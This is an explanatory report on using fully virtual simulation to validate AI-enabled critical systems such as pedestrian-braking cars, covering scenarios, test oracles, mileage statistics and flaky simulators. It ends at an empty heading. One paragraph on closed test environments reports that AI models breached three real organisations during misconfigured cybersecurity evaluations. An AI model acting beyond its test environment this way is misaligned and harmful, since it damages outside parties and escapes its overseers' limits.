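# Fully virtual simulation for validating AI-enabled critical systems

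## What is fully virtual simulation, and how does it differ from other tests?

Fully virtual simulation tests a system that contains artificial intelligence (AI) without using any of the system's physical parts. The AI software runs, but everything it interacts with is a computer model. For a car, this includes the road, the people on it, the camera and the brakes. Engineers use simulation mostly for cars and robots, and less often for aircraft, medical devices and industrial equipment.

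*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a fully virtual test of SMIRK, a research system that brakes when a car is about to hit a pedestrian. SMIRK exists only in simulation, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. The car is a model of an Audi A4 in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial simulator that also simulates the camera images, radar signals and brakes.

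Suppose a modelled pedestrian walks into the road ahead. The simulated radar detects an object, and SMIRK calculates how long the car will take to reach it if neither changes course or speed. If that time is less than 4 seconds (about 78 metres at 70 km/h, the highest speed SMIRK has to handle), SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a neural network trained to recognise pedestrians. If it detects one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training images, and a set of rules rejects impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes both checks, SMIRK brakes, always at full force. The simulator then slows the car, and the next camera image shows the pedestrian from the car's new position.

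The *system under test* is whatever the testers are judging. It can be all of SMIRK or only its pedestrian recognition component. Borg and colleagues wrote a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, to show that this component is safe enough.

A *scenario* describes the surroundings, the actors in them and what they do over time. In one SMIRK scenario, a woman in casual clothes starts 5 metres from the edge of the road and crosses at a right angle at 2 metres per second. Borg and colleagues combined four walking speeds, seven crossing angles and ten distances from the car, which gives 280 crossings from each side of the road.

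All of these scenarios lie within SMIRK's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is designed to work. SMIRK's domain is a single-lane asphalt road in open country, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The developers kept it this small so that they could finish a complete safety case, and they make no claim about snow or city streets.

Each run also needs a *test oracle*, the rule or program that decides whether it passed. SMIRK's main requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, so it can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for a "ghost" such as a traffic cone. An oracle that checked only for collisions would miss the second kind of failure. Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake in that case, whereas ghost braking gives the driver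 no chance to intervene.

The braking test above is a *closed loop*, because the system's actions change its next inputs. In an *open loop*, the system processes a fixed set of inputs that its actions don't affect. The SMIRK team also needed open-loop data, so they parked the modelled car, sent eight different human figures through 616 scenarios each, and recorded the camera's view at ten images per second. They used the images from those 4,928 runs to train the recognition network and to examine it afterwards.

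### What validation means for a critical system

Pedestrian braking is a critical function because people can die when it fails. *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems* (Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, defines a critical AI system as one that incorporates critical software and whose failure can cause substantial harm to the public. Laplante and colleagues look for such systems in 16 infrastructure sectors, including transport, health care, energy and dams.

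*Validating* a system means checking that it does its job in the setting where people will use it, while *verifying* it means checking that each stage of the work meets the conditions set beforehand for that stage. The requirements for SMIRK, an emergency braking system, cover only upright pedestrians, so a version could meet them all and still let the car drive over a person lying in the road. That version would pass verification, but whether it should pass validation depends on what drivers on country roads need from an emergency brake.

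In this report, a validated system is one that works as intended and fulfils its objectives in context, following Myllyaho and colleagues' *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems* (2021). Other sources distinguish validation from verification differently. Laplante and colleagues' glossary defines validation as a check against specified requirements, which is close to what others call verification. In the automotive standard ISO 21448, as Borg and colleagues summarise it, verification covers hazardous scenarios that the developers already know, and validation is the search for unknown ones.

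Machine-learning developers often use "validation" in another sense, to mean measuring a model's accuracy on held-out data, which are examples not used in its training. The SMIRK team kept three of the eight figures, including the child and the road worker, for a final test of the network. A good score on that test is evidence that the network can recognise people who were not in its training data, but it doesn't show that the car stops in time, which also depends on the radar, the 4-second threshold, the brakes and the delay between them.

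### What is real and what is modelled

Myllyaho and colleagues reviewed published tests of practical AI systems and sorted the methods into four families: trial, simulation, model-centred validation and expert opinion.

A trial runs the finished system in its real environment or a physical copy of it. One team, for instance, had children whose diagnoses were already known play a game that screens for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Model-centred validation tests the AI model alone, usually on held-out data, on the assumption that a good model makes a good system. Expert opinion comes from outsiders who know the work. For example, fire officers who considered a decision-support tool for emergency resources told its developers that they could accept lower accuracy than the developers had aimed for.

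Simulation places the system in an artificial environment. Myllyaho and colleagues divide simulation into three kinds by how much of the system is physically present. The table compares these with the two kinds of trial.

| Test | AI software | The system's physical parts | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully virtual simulation | Real | Modelled | Modelled |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real | Some real | Modelled, or artificial in some other way |
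| System-in-the-loop | Real | Real | Artificial, either virtual or built |
| Trial in a mock environment | Real | Real | A physical copy of the real setting |
| Trial in a real environment | Real | Real | Real |

*Hardware-in-the-loop* tests feed simulated inputs to some real hardware. Myllyaho and colleagues describe one in which a traffic simulator drives a physical steering wheel, and the testers read the wheel's angle to see whether the car would stay in its lane. Such a test can reveal faults that arise between hardware and software, whereas a fully virtual test can reveal them only if its model of the hardware is good enough.

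*System-in-the-loop* tests use the complete system. For example, a drone hovers in a laboratory while a computer copies its movements into a virtual landscape, where it follows a virtual cow. The surroundings can also be physical. The developers of a service robot for an elderly-care centre first gave it typical tasks in a laboratory. The robot invited people to "touch me", meaning its screen, but in later tests people touched it anywhere, which the laboratory simulation had not revealed. Myllyaho and colleagues admit that the border between such a test and a trial in a mock environment can be arbitrary.

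The abbreviation "SIL" causes confusion because it has two meanings. Myllyaho and colleagues use it for system-in-the-loop, where the whole physical system is present. In the literature on automated driving, it usually means software-in-the-loop, where driving software interacts with a simulated environment. This is close to what Myllyaho and colleagues call fully virtual. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) gives the current driving vocabulary, which also includes model-in-the-loop (the driving logic is itself a computational model) and vehicle-in-the-loop (a physical vehicle interacts with a partly or fully virtual environment).

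They warn that none of these labels shows exactly which components are real. They recommend stating this separately for six parts of a test: the road and weather, the other actors, the sensing, the estimate of the vehicle's position, the steering and braking, and the computer with its driving software. This takes more work than using a label, but a reader can check it. In a fully virtual test, the first five parts are all models, and the driving software runs on whatever computer the testers have.

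When a direct test is too dangerous or expensive, Laplante and colleagues propose testing a similar but less dangerous system and transferring the results if the two systems prove similar enough. For a self-driving car, the substitute could be a robot vacuum cleaner or a robot weed killer.

### What the 2021 review found

Myllyaho and colleagues searched four databases between November 2019 and March 2020 and found 1,164 papers. They narrowed these to 372 by title and abstract, to 142 by full text, and to 90 by requiring that the test environment be at least realistic. One author made the selection and discussed unclear cases with the others. In about 72% of the 90 papers, the environment was realistic but not real, and only three papers described a system in active use in industry.

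Trials were the most common method, reported in 55 of the 90 papers. Thirty-one papers used some kind of simulation. Of these, 18 used fully virtual simulation, and 11 of those 18 applied it to cars or robots. Thirteen papers combined several methods, and all of them included a trial.

The reviewers also scored each paper for rigour, with up to one point each for describing the context, describing the study design and discussing the validity of the result. Only one of the 18 fully virtual papers scored 2.5 or more out of 3. Papers on other methods did little better. Of all 90 papers, seven reached that score and 76 did not discuss validity at all. Reporting was weak across AI testing at the time, not just in simulation papers.

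In that one stronger paper, the test cases were models of real traffic situations. The testers replaced one vehicle in each situation with a virtual autonomous car, let it navigate the modelled traffic, and had the simulator report every breach of the safety constraints they had specified.

In all 18 papers, a simulator generates the inputs that the real setting would have supplied. The papers differ in how the testers chose what to simulate. Some testers designed the tests by hand. Others wrote an ontology (a machine-readable description of the things in a domain, their relations and the rules that bind them) or a set of constraints, which the simulator expanded into combinations. Another approach was fault injection, which deliberately introduces errors into the software or into established scenarios to find which components and test cases are most prone to failure.

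These counts are now out of date. Lambertenghi and colleagues found 235 studies in driving alone on the reality gap, the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the corresponding real situation.

### Is a folder of images a simulation?

In *Using simulation*, the University of York's practical guidance on machine learning in vehicles, Ryan, Fetcher and Imai define the fully virtual test more loosely. They require only that the machine-learning component runs in isolation, with electronic inputs and electronic recording of its outputs. Their example is an image classifier that runs on a PC with a stored image file. They also ran an autonomous golf cart's software in a virtual road environment. Their example of a hardware-in-the-loop test is a vehicle in a room full of monitors, which Myllyaho and colleagues would call system-in-the-loop.

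The image test is fully virtual in the sense that no physical part of the vehicle is present, but it is open-loop and checks only whether the network labels the images correctly. A braking system has to stop the car, and a network's average score can hide a failure to do so. At ten images per second, one missed image delays SMIRK by a tenth of a second. Ten missed images in a row delay it by a full second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels about 19 metres. The average score would be the same if those ten misses were scattered over a long recording.

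Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared open-loop and closed-loop tests. They took three publicly available neural networks that steer a car from camera images and generated random scenarios in the simulator PreScan. In the open-loop test, they measured the average gap between the network's steering angle and the correct one. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the simulated car, and they measured how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane, counting 1.5 metres or more as a safety violation.

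Every large error in the open-loop test corresponded to a severe violation in the closed loop, but many violations also came from networks whose open-loop errors were small. In a closed loop, a slight steering error puts the car slightly out of place, the next image comes from that wrong position, and the errors accumulate. They don't accumulate in the open-loop test, because each stored image comes from where the car should have been.

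Ul Haq and colleagues then looked for conditions under which the open-loop test, which takes fewer resources, would be enough. They found none that predicted agreement between the two tests with a probability above 71%, which is too low to justify skipping the closed-loop test. Errors have time to build up in steering, so the gap between the tests may be smaller for a single decision to brake. A bad open-loop result is still a good reason to stop and repair the network, but passing the test shows little about how the vehicle will drive.

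An open-loop test loses much less when the system's decisions do not affect what it senses next. The satellite edition of the University of York's *Using simulation* describes a design for a spacecraft that detects wildfires and sends alerts to the ground. The alerts do not change its orbit or where its camera points, so its developers could test the detection on real satellite images of Oregon. A satellite that turned its camera towards a suspected fire would need a simulator that generates new data as the satellite moves.

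## What does it let testers do that real trials do not?

In a fully virtual test, a car that brakes too late hits a simulated pedestrian, so nobody gets hurt. A road test, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, exposes other road users to the failures testers are trying to find. In some of SMIRK's scenarios, a pedestrian crosses in front of a moving car in a way that would be unsafe for a volunteer. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, tests its software in simulated near-collisions and bad weather for the same reason, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

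The test is harmless only if the virtual environment is closed, meaning that nothing the system does can have an effect outside it. A simulated car meets this condition almost automatically, because its steering commands go to a mathematical model. A software agent (an AI program that carries out computer tasks by itself) may act through a network, where the same command can work on both a simulated server and a real one. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let its models breach three real organisations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Testers have to check that such an agent is isolated before the test starts, because the simulation doesn't isolate it.

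### Rare events and single changes

A simulator lets testers create rare events instead of waiting for them to happen on a real road. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a neural network that generates camera images and lidar data (distance measurements made with laser light) for scenes that Waymo's cars have rarely or never encountered. The examples include a flooded cul-de-sac, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and an elephant. Engineers can describe a scene in words, or place the road users and set the traffic lights themselves. The examples show that Waymo can generate such scenes, but not how well its software drives in them.

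A person or program still has to think of each event to simulate. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist, told Axios in *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) that even the best simulators can't predict every random hazard. As a small example, people touched the elderly-care robot in places its developers had not expected.

A simulator also lets testers change one factor and keep everything else the same. If a car stops in time on a dry Monday and too late on a wet Tuesday, the cause could be the rain, the light, the traffic or the pedestrian. In a simulator, testers can repeat Monday's scenario and add only the rain. If the car now stops too late, the rain is the cause, provided the simulator gives the same result each time it runs the same scenario, which not all do. Waymo's engineers can change the weather or the time of day in this way. They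 can also change the car's own action, for instance to find out whether it could safely have kept going when it gave way.

### Knowing the right answer

A test oracle needs a record of what was there to judge a run. On a real road, someone has to measure this or label the recordings by hand. In a simulator, the program that draws a pedestrian already contains the pedestrian's exact position.

In *Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) used simulated faces to test a neural network that finds 27 points on a driver's face. Their industrial partner, IEE, was developing a system that warns drivers who aren't watching the road, or takes control from them. Labelling 27 points by hand in thousands of photographs is slow, and existing photographs cover only the faces and poses that someone has recorded. With simulated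 faces, the team could vary the head's posture and compare each predicted point with its true position. They called an error severe if it was at least 5% of the face's height or width, whichever was larger.

A guided search found images that caused severe errors for 93% of the points on average, compared with 41% for a random search. The 93% is not a failure rate, because many of these errors were unavoidable. For example, the simulator records the position of a point hidden by a shadow, but no network could find that point in the image. The results still helped IEE, because the team could work out which conditions, such as certain head postures, led to severe errors. IEE could then retrain the network on those conditions or rely on other points.

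### Testing early, in parallel and again

In many fields, engineers build a simulation model before the product, and Ul Haq and colleagues recommend using it for early tests. A design fault costs less to correct at this stage. However, engineers cannot yet compare the model with the hardware.

Simulated runs don't depend on each other, so a thousand computers can carry out a thousand runs at once. To run more of them, Waymo trains smaller versions of its simulation models that need less computing power. Even so, no tester can run every possible scenario. SMIRK's 280 crossings come from only three factors, and ten factors with ten values each would give 10 billion combinations. Myllyaho and colleagues cite Menghi and colleagues, who warn that there can be too many possible states even for a simulation to handle unless testers apply it purposefully.

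The ability to repeat tests matters most when the software changes. An update can alter how a car behaves in situations the developers weren't thinking about, so evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. On the road, testers would have to start counting miles again, whereas in a simulator they can run the new version through all the old scenarios.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo ran its software through more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo compared the new release with the previous one and with a reference model of a driver, which it describes as an unimpaired human who is watching the danger. The new release braked earlier in some situations where the old one would have passed, and the number of simulated collisions went up.

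The result may not be a step backwards, because slowing down instead of passing also changed when the reference driver began to evade. Only one additional collision involved both the software and the reference driver. Waymo judged the new behaviour to be more cautious, found that the release still met its acceptance criteria and made no further changes. Retesting exposed the side effect before release, but deciding whether it mattered took human judgement, and Waymo was judging its own product.

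### How many real miles would be enough?

Traffic deaths are so rare per mile that testers could drive a fleet for years and learn little about them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 road deaths that year.

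Suppose a car has a fatal failure on average *r* times per mile, where *r* is very small. The chance that it completes one mile without such a failure is 1 − *r*. The chance that it completes *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*).

A clean record is convincing only if a car as dangerous as the benchmark would have been unlikely to achieve it. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no higher than 5%:

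e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3.0 / *r*

With *r* = 1.09 per 100 million miles, *n* is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

Those miles would show only that the cars are probably no worse than the benchmark. If the cars' death rate is about the same as the human one, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate it to within 20%. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Testing for more common events takes far less driving. Reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, so by the same formula the cars would have to drive about 4 million miles without one.

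Ten years later, one company, Waymo, has driven about as far as the formula requires. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), the total grows by about 50 million miles every quarter, so it should have passed 275 million in July.

However, the formula applies only to a record without deaths, and Waymo's record includes at least one. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, as the Arizona Daily Star reported in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). The Waymo car may not have been to blame, but the human benchmark includes every death regardless of fault. Kalra and Paddock's method requires about 435 million miles with one death, and more with each further death.

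The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, although Waymo has changed its software many times along the way. The benchmark is also an imperfect fit because it covers all US roads. Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average because crash rates differ so much from place to place.

We can already learn a lot about less rare events from Waymo's real miles. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. This is Waymo's own analysis, but it uses public crash reports and peer-reviewed methods. However, such evidence comes only after the cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles among the public. Kalra and Paddock asked how to establish safety before release, and they concluded that test driving alone can't do it.

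### Why more simulated miles do not solve the problem

Simulated miles are much easier to collect than road miles. In February 2026 Waymo said its software had driven billions of miles in virtual worlds. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), published in August, mentions the millions of road miles its cars travel each week and "tens of billions in simulation". It is unclear from the wording whether the simulation figure is weekly or a running total.

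Driving 10 billion simulated miles without a death would show with 95% confidence that the death rate in the simulation was below 0.03 per 100 million miles, about 36 times lower than the rate for human drivers. That result would apply to real roads only if the simulated situations resembled real ones and occurred as often as they do in reality.

The real death rate is a sum over all the situations a car can meet. Each situation adds its frequency per mile multiplied by the chance that it ends in a death. Suppose a certain kind of crossing occurs once in a million miles, and the car kills someone in one of every hundred. This crossing alone causes one death per 100 million miles, which is almost the entire rate for human drivers. If the crossing occurs a tenth as often in the simulator as on real roads, it appears to cause only a tenth of a death over that distance, and if the designers left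 it out, it appears to cause none. Simulating more miles reduces the random error in the estimate but does not correct this bias.

With a good simulator, testers can measure how often the car fails in a given situation, but not how often that situation occurs in reality, because they chose its frequency in the simulation themselves or took it from their data. They usually include dangerous situations far more often than they occur on real roads, since uneventful miles teach them little, and must correct for this before they can estimate a real crash rate.

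Simulated drivers also have to behave like real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a program that generates crash scenarios, and compares its output with real crashes. In the real crashes, drivers typically braked harder as the collision approached. CrashSim reproduced this, but in two earlier programs the other vehicles mostly kept accelerating towards the car under test. A car that fails to escape a vehicle accelerating towards it may still cope well with an ordinary driver who notices the danger late and brakes. CrashSim's own developers made the comparison and had an interest in the result.

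Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, objects to using simulated data both to build a virtual world and to check it. She told Axios that errors in the data will then corrupt the check too. Raquel Urtasun, the head of the self-driving company Waabi, agrees that developers should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators rely on it. She claims that Waabi's own simulator scores 99.7% for realism, using a method the company devised. Comparisons with real driving are needed to show whether such scores predict results on the road.

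### Replaying what happened on real roads

Testers can get realistic frequencies by taking situations from real traffic and simulating only the dangerous moments. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes this as a "simulated deployment". The car drives itself on public roads with a trained operator on board. Whenever the operator takes over, Waymo simulates what the car would have done otherwise. It then estimates how many collisions would have happened without the operator and compares the result with human crash rates.

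*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a simulation that starts from the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration just before the operator took over. Waymo runs the same version of the driving software on the recorded sensor data and calculates where the car would have gone. It then checks whether the simulated car would have occupied the same space as another road user at any moment.

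An overlap between cars in the simulation doesn't always mean they would have crashed. Suppose the operator accelerated away, but the software would have braked. The recorded car behind keeps following its old path and drives through the simulated one, whereas a real driver would probably have braked too. Waymo therefore replaces the recorded movement, where necessary, with a model of how people normally react. The estimated number of collisions depends on that model. If the modelled drivers react faster than real ones, the software looks safer than it is. Waymo called its understanding of human behaviour an active area of research, and it rejected the idea that either simulation or driving alone could justify releasing a car.

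Waymo also used these replays to check its 13,000 collision scenarios. It compared the scenarios with the collisions that would have followed real takeovers, to see whether they covered the difficulties its cars had met on the road.

Researchers can also replay fatal crashes by reconstructing them and putting the automated driver in place of a human one. *PCASim* (2026), a paper on generating hazardous traffic for tests, cites a study in *Accident Analysis & Prevention* in which Waymo did this. These replays let testers study fatal situations without the long wait for them to occur on the road, but they require more assumptions than replaying a takeover. The automated car wasn't there to record the scene, so investigators have to infer positions and speeds from the evidence left by the crash. They also have to assume what the car's sensors would have detected and how other people would have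 reacted to a different driver.

Even a perfect reconstruction would cover only crashes that human drivers had. An automated driver that never gets drunk or tired should avoid many of them, but it may crash in situations that people handle without trouble. Those situations don't appear in records of human crashes, so testers can't use the share of deaths it avoids to estimate how many people it would kill.

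## How does a simulator replace the real environment?

A simulator calculates what the system would sense at each moment and what its last command would have done. Driving simulators divide time into small steps, as Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) explain in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, and exchange data with the driving software at every step. For a car that brakes for pedestrians, one cycle of a closed loop goes like this:

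1. The simulator moves the pedestrian and any other actors to their new positions.
2. It calculates what the car's sensors would detect from where the car is now, for example a camera image.
3. It passes these readings to the AI software.
4. The software returns a command, such as full braking.
5. The simulator applies the command to a model of the car, which gives the car's new speed and position.
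6. The simulated clock advances by one step, perhaps a twentieth of a second.
7. A program checks the safety rules, such as whether the car has touched the pedestrian.

The cycle repeats until the car reaches its destination or time runs out. Some testers record the whole run and check the rules only at the end.

### A model of a braking car

Step 5 needs equations for how the car moves. If a car travels at speed *v* and its brakes slow it at a constant rate *a*, then after a step of length Δ*t*:

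new speed = *v* − *a*Δ*t*

new position = old position + *v*Δ*t* − ½*a*(Δ*t*)²

*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes an automated parking system that the car-parts maker DENSO tests in simulation. The car drives at up to 2.8 metres per second (10 km/h), and full braking slows it by 7 metres per second every second. In steps of 0.1 seconds, its speed falls from 2.8 to 2.1, 1.4, 0.7 and then 0. It stops after 0.56 metres, matching the textbook formula for stopping distance, *v*²/(2*a*).

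A cruder simulator might assume that the car keeps its old speed until the end of each step. The car would then take 0.70 metres to stop, so it would hit a pedestrian standing 0.60 metres ahead, whom the first car missed. Shortening the steps to 0.01 seconds reduces the stopping distance to 0.574 metres but requires ten times as many calculations.

The result also depends on *a*. On a level road, tyres cannot slow a car at more than the friction coefficient times 9.8 metres per second squared. If a wet surface has a coefficient of 0.4, the parking car needs about 1 metre to stop. At 70 km/h, the top speed for SMIRK, the same loss of grip lengthens the stopping distance from 27 to 48 metres. A detailed model would also include the time the brakes take to build up pressure and how the tyres slip.

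Other devices need other equations. For an automated insulin pump, they would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to a dose.

### What has to be modelled

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six parts, which also serve as a checklist for building a simulator. If a part is missing or too perfect, the test can't reveal failures that start there.

| Part | What the simulator has to supply | Failures a test misses without it |
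|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The road, the light and the weather | Skidding on a wet bend |
| Actors | Other road users and their behaviour | Hitting someone who steps out |
| Perception | Sensor readings, including their flaws | Overlooking a person or braking for a shadow |
| Localisation | An estimate of the car's own position, including its error | Leaving the lane because the estimate is wrong |
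| Actuation | The response of the steering, brakes and car body | Stopping too late |
| Control hardware | The speed and delays of the car's computer | Sending the right command too late |

For example, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, kept all simulated pedestrians standing on the pavement. Their tests could reveal collisions with other vehicles, but not whether a car would stop for someone crossing the road.

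Testers sometimes deliberately leave out a part. In the DENSO simulator, the route planner receives the true positions of obstacles directly from the simulator, while the emergency brake relies on a neural network that detects objects in the camera images. Testers can therefore find cases where the car fails to brake because the network missed a pedestrian, but not cases where it plans a bad route because it misjudged where a parked car was.

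A fully virtual test runs the system's software without its control hardware, an omission that is easy to overlook. For example, DENSO's requirements set a maximum time for one round of sensing, planning and acting. Meeting this limit on a fast office computer doesn't show that the computer in the car would meet it.

Even when all six parts are present, each model leaves something out. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2020) gives as examples jolts from a bumpy road, water damage to equipment and changes in temperature.

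### Joining several simulators together

One program rarely models everything well, so engineers often use *co-simulation*, in which separate simulators each calculate their own part and exchange results at fixed steps. One may draw the street while another calculates the car's motion. Between exchanges, each simulator uses the last values it received. If they exchange data every 0.1 seconds, a brake command can be delayed by almost that long, while a car at 70 km/h travels nearly 2 metres. More frequent exchanges reduce the error but slow the simulation.

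DENSO's platform combines the driving simulator Simcenter Prescan with MATLAB/Simulink, which engineers use to model systems, and connects the object detector through ROS, a software framework for robots. Data can arrive late or in the wrong order at each connection.

### Simulators and digital twins

A *digital twin* exchanges data with a particular physical system, though people often use the term for any detailed simulator. *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (Liu and David, 2025) treats the simulator as one component of the twin. When the simulator's model is incomplete or out of date, the twin can collect new measurements from the physical system, or experiment on it, and use the results to correct the model. For instance, if the brakes on a delivery robot wear down, its twin can measure the longer stops and lower the value of *a*.

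A fully virtual test can use a digital twin's simulator, but it doesn't need a twin. SMIRK has no physical counterpart, so its simulator can't be a twin. Where a counterpart exists, readers can't tell from the label "twin" alone how recent the measurements are. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that twins differ in what data they exchange and in which direction.

### How a test reaches the simulator

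The simulator runs only what it receives, so another program has to supply the scenarios and collect the results. Esen and Liao arrange DENSO's platform in three layers to do this.

The top layer holds the requirements, the operational design domain and a database of scenarios. In the main example, two pedestrians walk out from between parked cars, and the nearer one may hide the other from the camera. The second then steps into the car's path. The safety goal is that the moving car never collides with a pedestrian. The domain sets limits such as the car's speed and a minimum lane width of 3 metres for one-way traffic. The engineers use these limits to turn the general description into scenarios with exact numbers.

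The middle layer, test management, sends scenarios to the simulator, scores each result by how close the car came to failing, and uses the scores to choose more dangerous scenarios. Other programs in this layer test single components, such as the object detector.

The simulator forms the bottom layer. Its camera model produces images, and the object detector turns them into a list of objects. The emergency brake uses this list to adjust the planned speed and steering. Another learned component then sends commands to the model of the car's motion to keep the car on the planned path.

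Other programs monitor the system while it runs. When Esen and Liao put an unfamiliar object such as an animal in the car park, the detector usually failed to recognise it because its training images had included nothing similar. A monitor compared the detector's output with separate estimates of depth and motion, detected the mismatch and sent a warning to another component, which could stop the car. Engineers can then add animals to the training images and run the tests again.

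### How much detail to pay for

More detailed simulators take longer to run. In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), each scenario took about 13 minutes on average in CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator that needs powerful hardware.

Amini and colleagues found that a run of CARLA with Pylot, a driving system made of separate modules, took 5.6 minutes on average. Their 10,000 runs would take about 39 days if done one after another on one computer. A run with Transfuser, which uses a single neural network to turn sensor data into driving commands, took 12 minutes, so they generated only 100 tests for it instead of 1,000 and dropped it from their later experiments.

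MetaDrive is a much lighter simulator. The version Osikowicz and colleagues used had no pedestrians or cyclists, so it would be useless for testing SMIRK, but it could test whether a car keeps its lane in traffic. The right amount of detail depends on the question. Testers can use the equations above and exact positions to check whether a 4-second braking threshold leaves enough room to stop, but they need realistic images to check whether a network recognises a person in a dim garage.

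### The golf cart that ran out of time

TIGARS, a British-Japanese research project, shows what can happen when a simulator is too slow. Bloomfield and colleagues tested a modified Yamaha golf cart, intended as a taxi on private land, that adjusts its speed to the people and vehicles ahead. The cart uses a neural network to recognise objects, a stereo camera to estimate their distance, and lidar as a check. The team tested the cart's software in a fully virtual environment called ViViD, and the cart itself on rollers in a laboratory.

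ViViD could not simulate the complete lidar scan fast enough. The team kept only the front part, 15 degrees to each side, so that the software took about as long to run as on the real cart. The narrower scan did not affect their tests, but ViViD could not have been used for a test in which someone approached from the side.

Even on a very powerful computer, ViViD processed only about 57 seconds of data per minute, and the delay accumulated, so a ten-minute run would end about half a minute behind. If a cart compares distances from two sensors and the data from one is delayed, its software compares readings from different moments. If a pedestrian walks at 2 metres per second and one reading is half a second old, the two distance readings differ by a metre even though both sensors are working properly.

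The timing also varied from one run to the next, so the same test did not always give the same result. The team tried to synchronize the lidar and object-detection data with the slowest input, but this solved only part of the problem. They concluded they would have needed a simulator with strict real-time execution, which was impractical with off-the-shelf software.

This undermined their *regression tests*, the tests that engineers repeat after a software change. Suppose the cart stops 1 metre from a pedestrian with the old software and half a metre away with the new. The new software may have made the cart less safe, or the brake command may have arrived 0.2 seconds later in the second run, which at 2.5 metres per second would explain the whole difference. The team could no longer assume that only the software had changed, so they had to examine each result closely.

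The laboratory tests also had problems. The team imitated a car ahead with a panel showing a picture of the back of a car, and the network often classified the whole panel as a "bed", probably because of the white space around the picture. But the tests also exposed a weakness in the cart's design, because a single mistaken brake signal made the cart slow to a complete stop before it could accelerate again. Neither this weakness nor the lidar's trouble with obstacles in the camera's blind spot had appeared in ViViD. In both environments, the camera's distance estimates were unreliable, especially for close objects.

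TIGARS was a small project that used off-the-shelf tools in 2020, so its figures don't apply to simulators in general. Ryan and colleagues, who worked on it, conclude that testers have to establish how far they can trust the simulator itself, including how well it is built.

### When the same test passes and fails

Many simulators give inconsistent results even when they have enough time. Engineers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the test or the software. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) found that vehicles and pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA took noticeably different paths in repeated runs with identical starting conditions.

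Two later teams each ran every test ten times to measure how often such differences change the outcome. For Amini and colleagues, the table gives the rate for the safety rule with the most flaky tests.

| Team | Simulator and driving system | Tests | Flaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osikowicz and colleagues | CARLA with TransFuser++ | 128 | 31% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | MetaDrive with its own driver | 200 | 0% |
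| Amini and colleagues | CARLA with its own driver | 1,000 | 16% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA with Pylot | 1,000 | 6% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA with Transfuser | 100 | 40% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG with its own driver | 1,000 | 74% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, lane-keeping only | 1,000 | 1% |

The rates vary widely even within one simulator, so they also depend on the driving software and the task being tested. The 31% may overstate the problem, because Osikowicz and colleagues counted any change in the number of violations. A car that runs one red light in the first run and two in the second fails both times, but they would count that test as flaky. They also used an old version of CARLA, and its developers say later versions are more consistent.

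In one scenario, the car met another at a four-way junction. Depending on the run, it passed safely, hit the other car, got stuck facing it, or got stuck and then caused several collisions. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that tiny differences in the cars' positions grew into completely different outcomes. In the most inconsistent scenario, a software bug let the car drive straight through a solid street barrier every time, but CARLA recorded between zero and five collisions.

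### Should testers throw flaky tests away?

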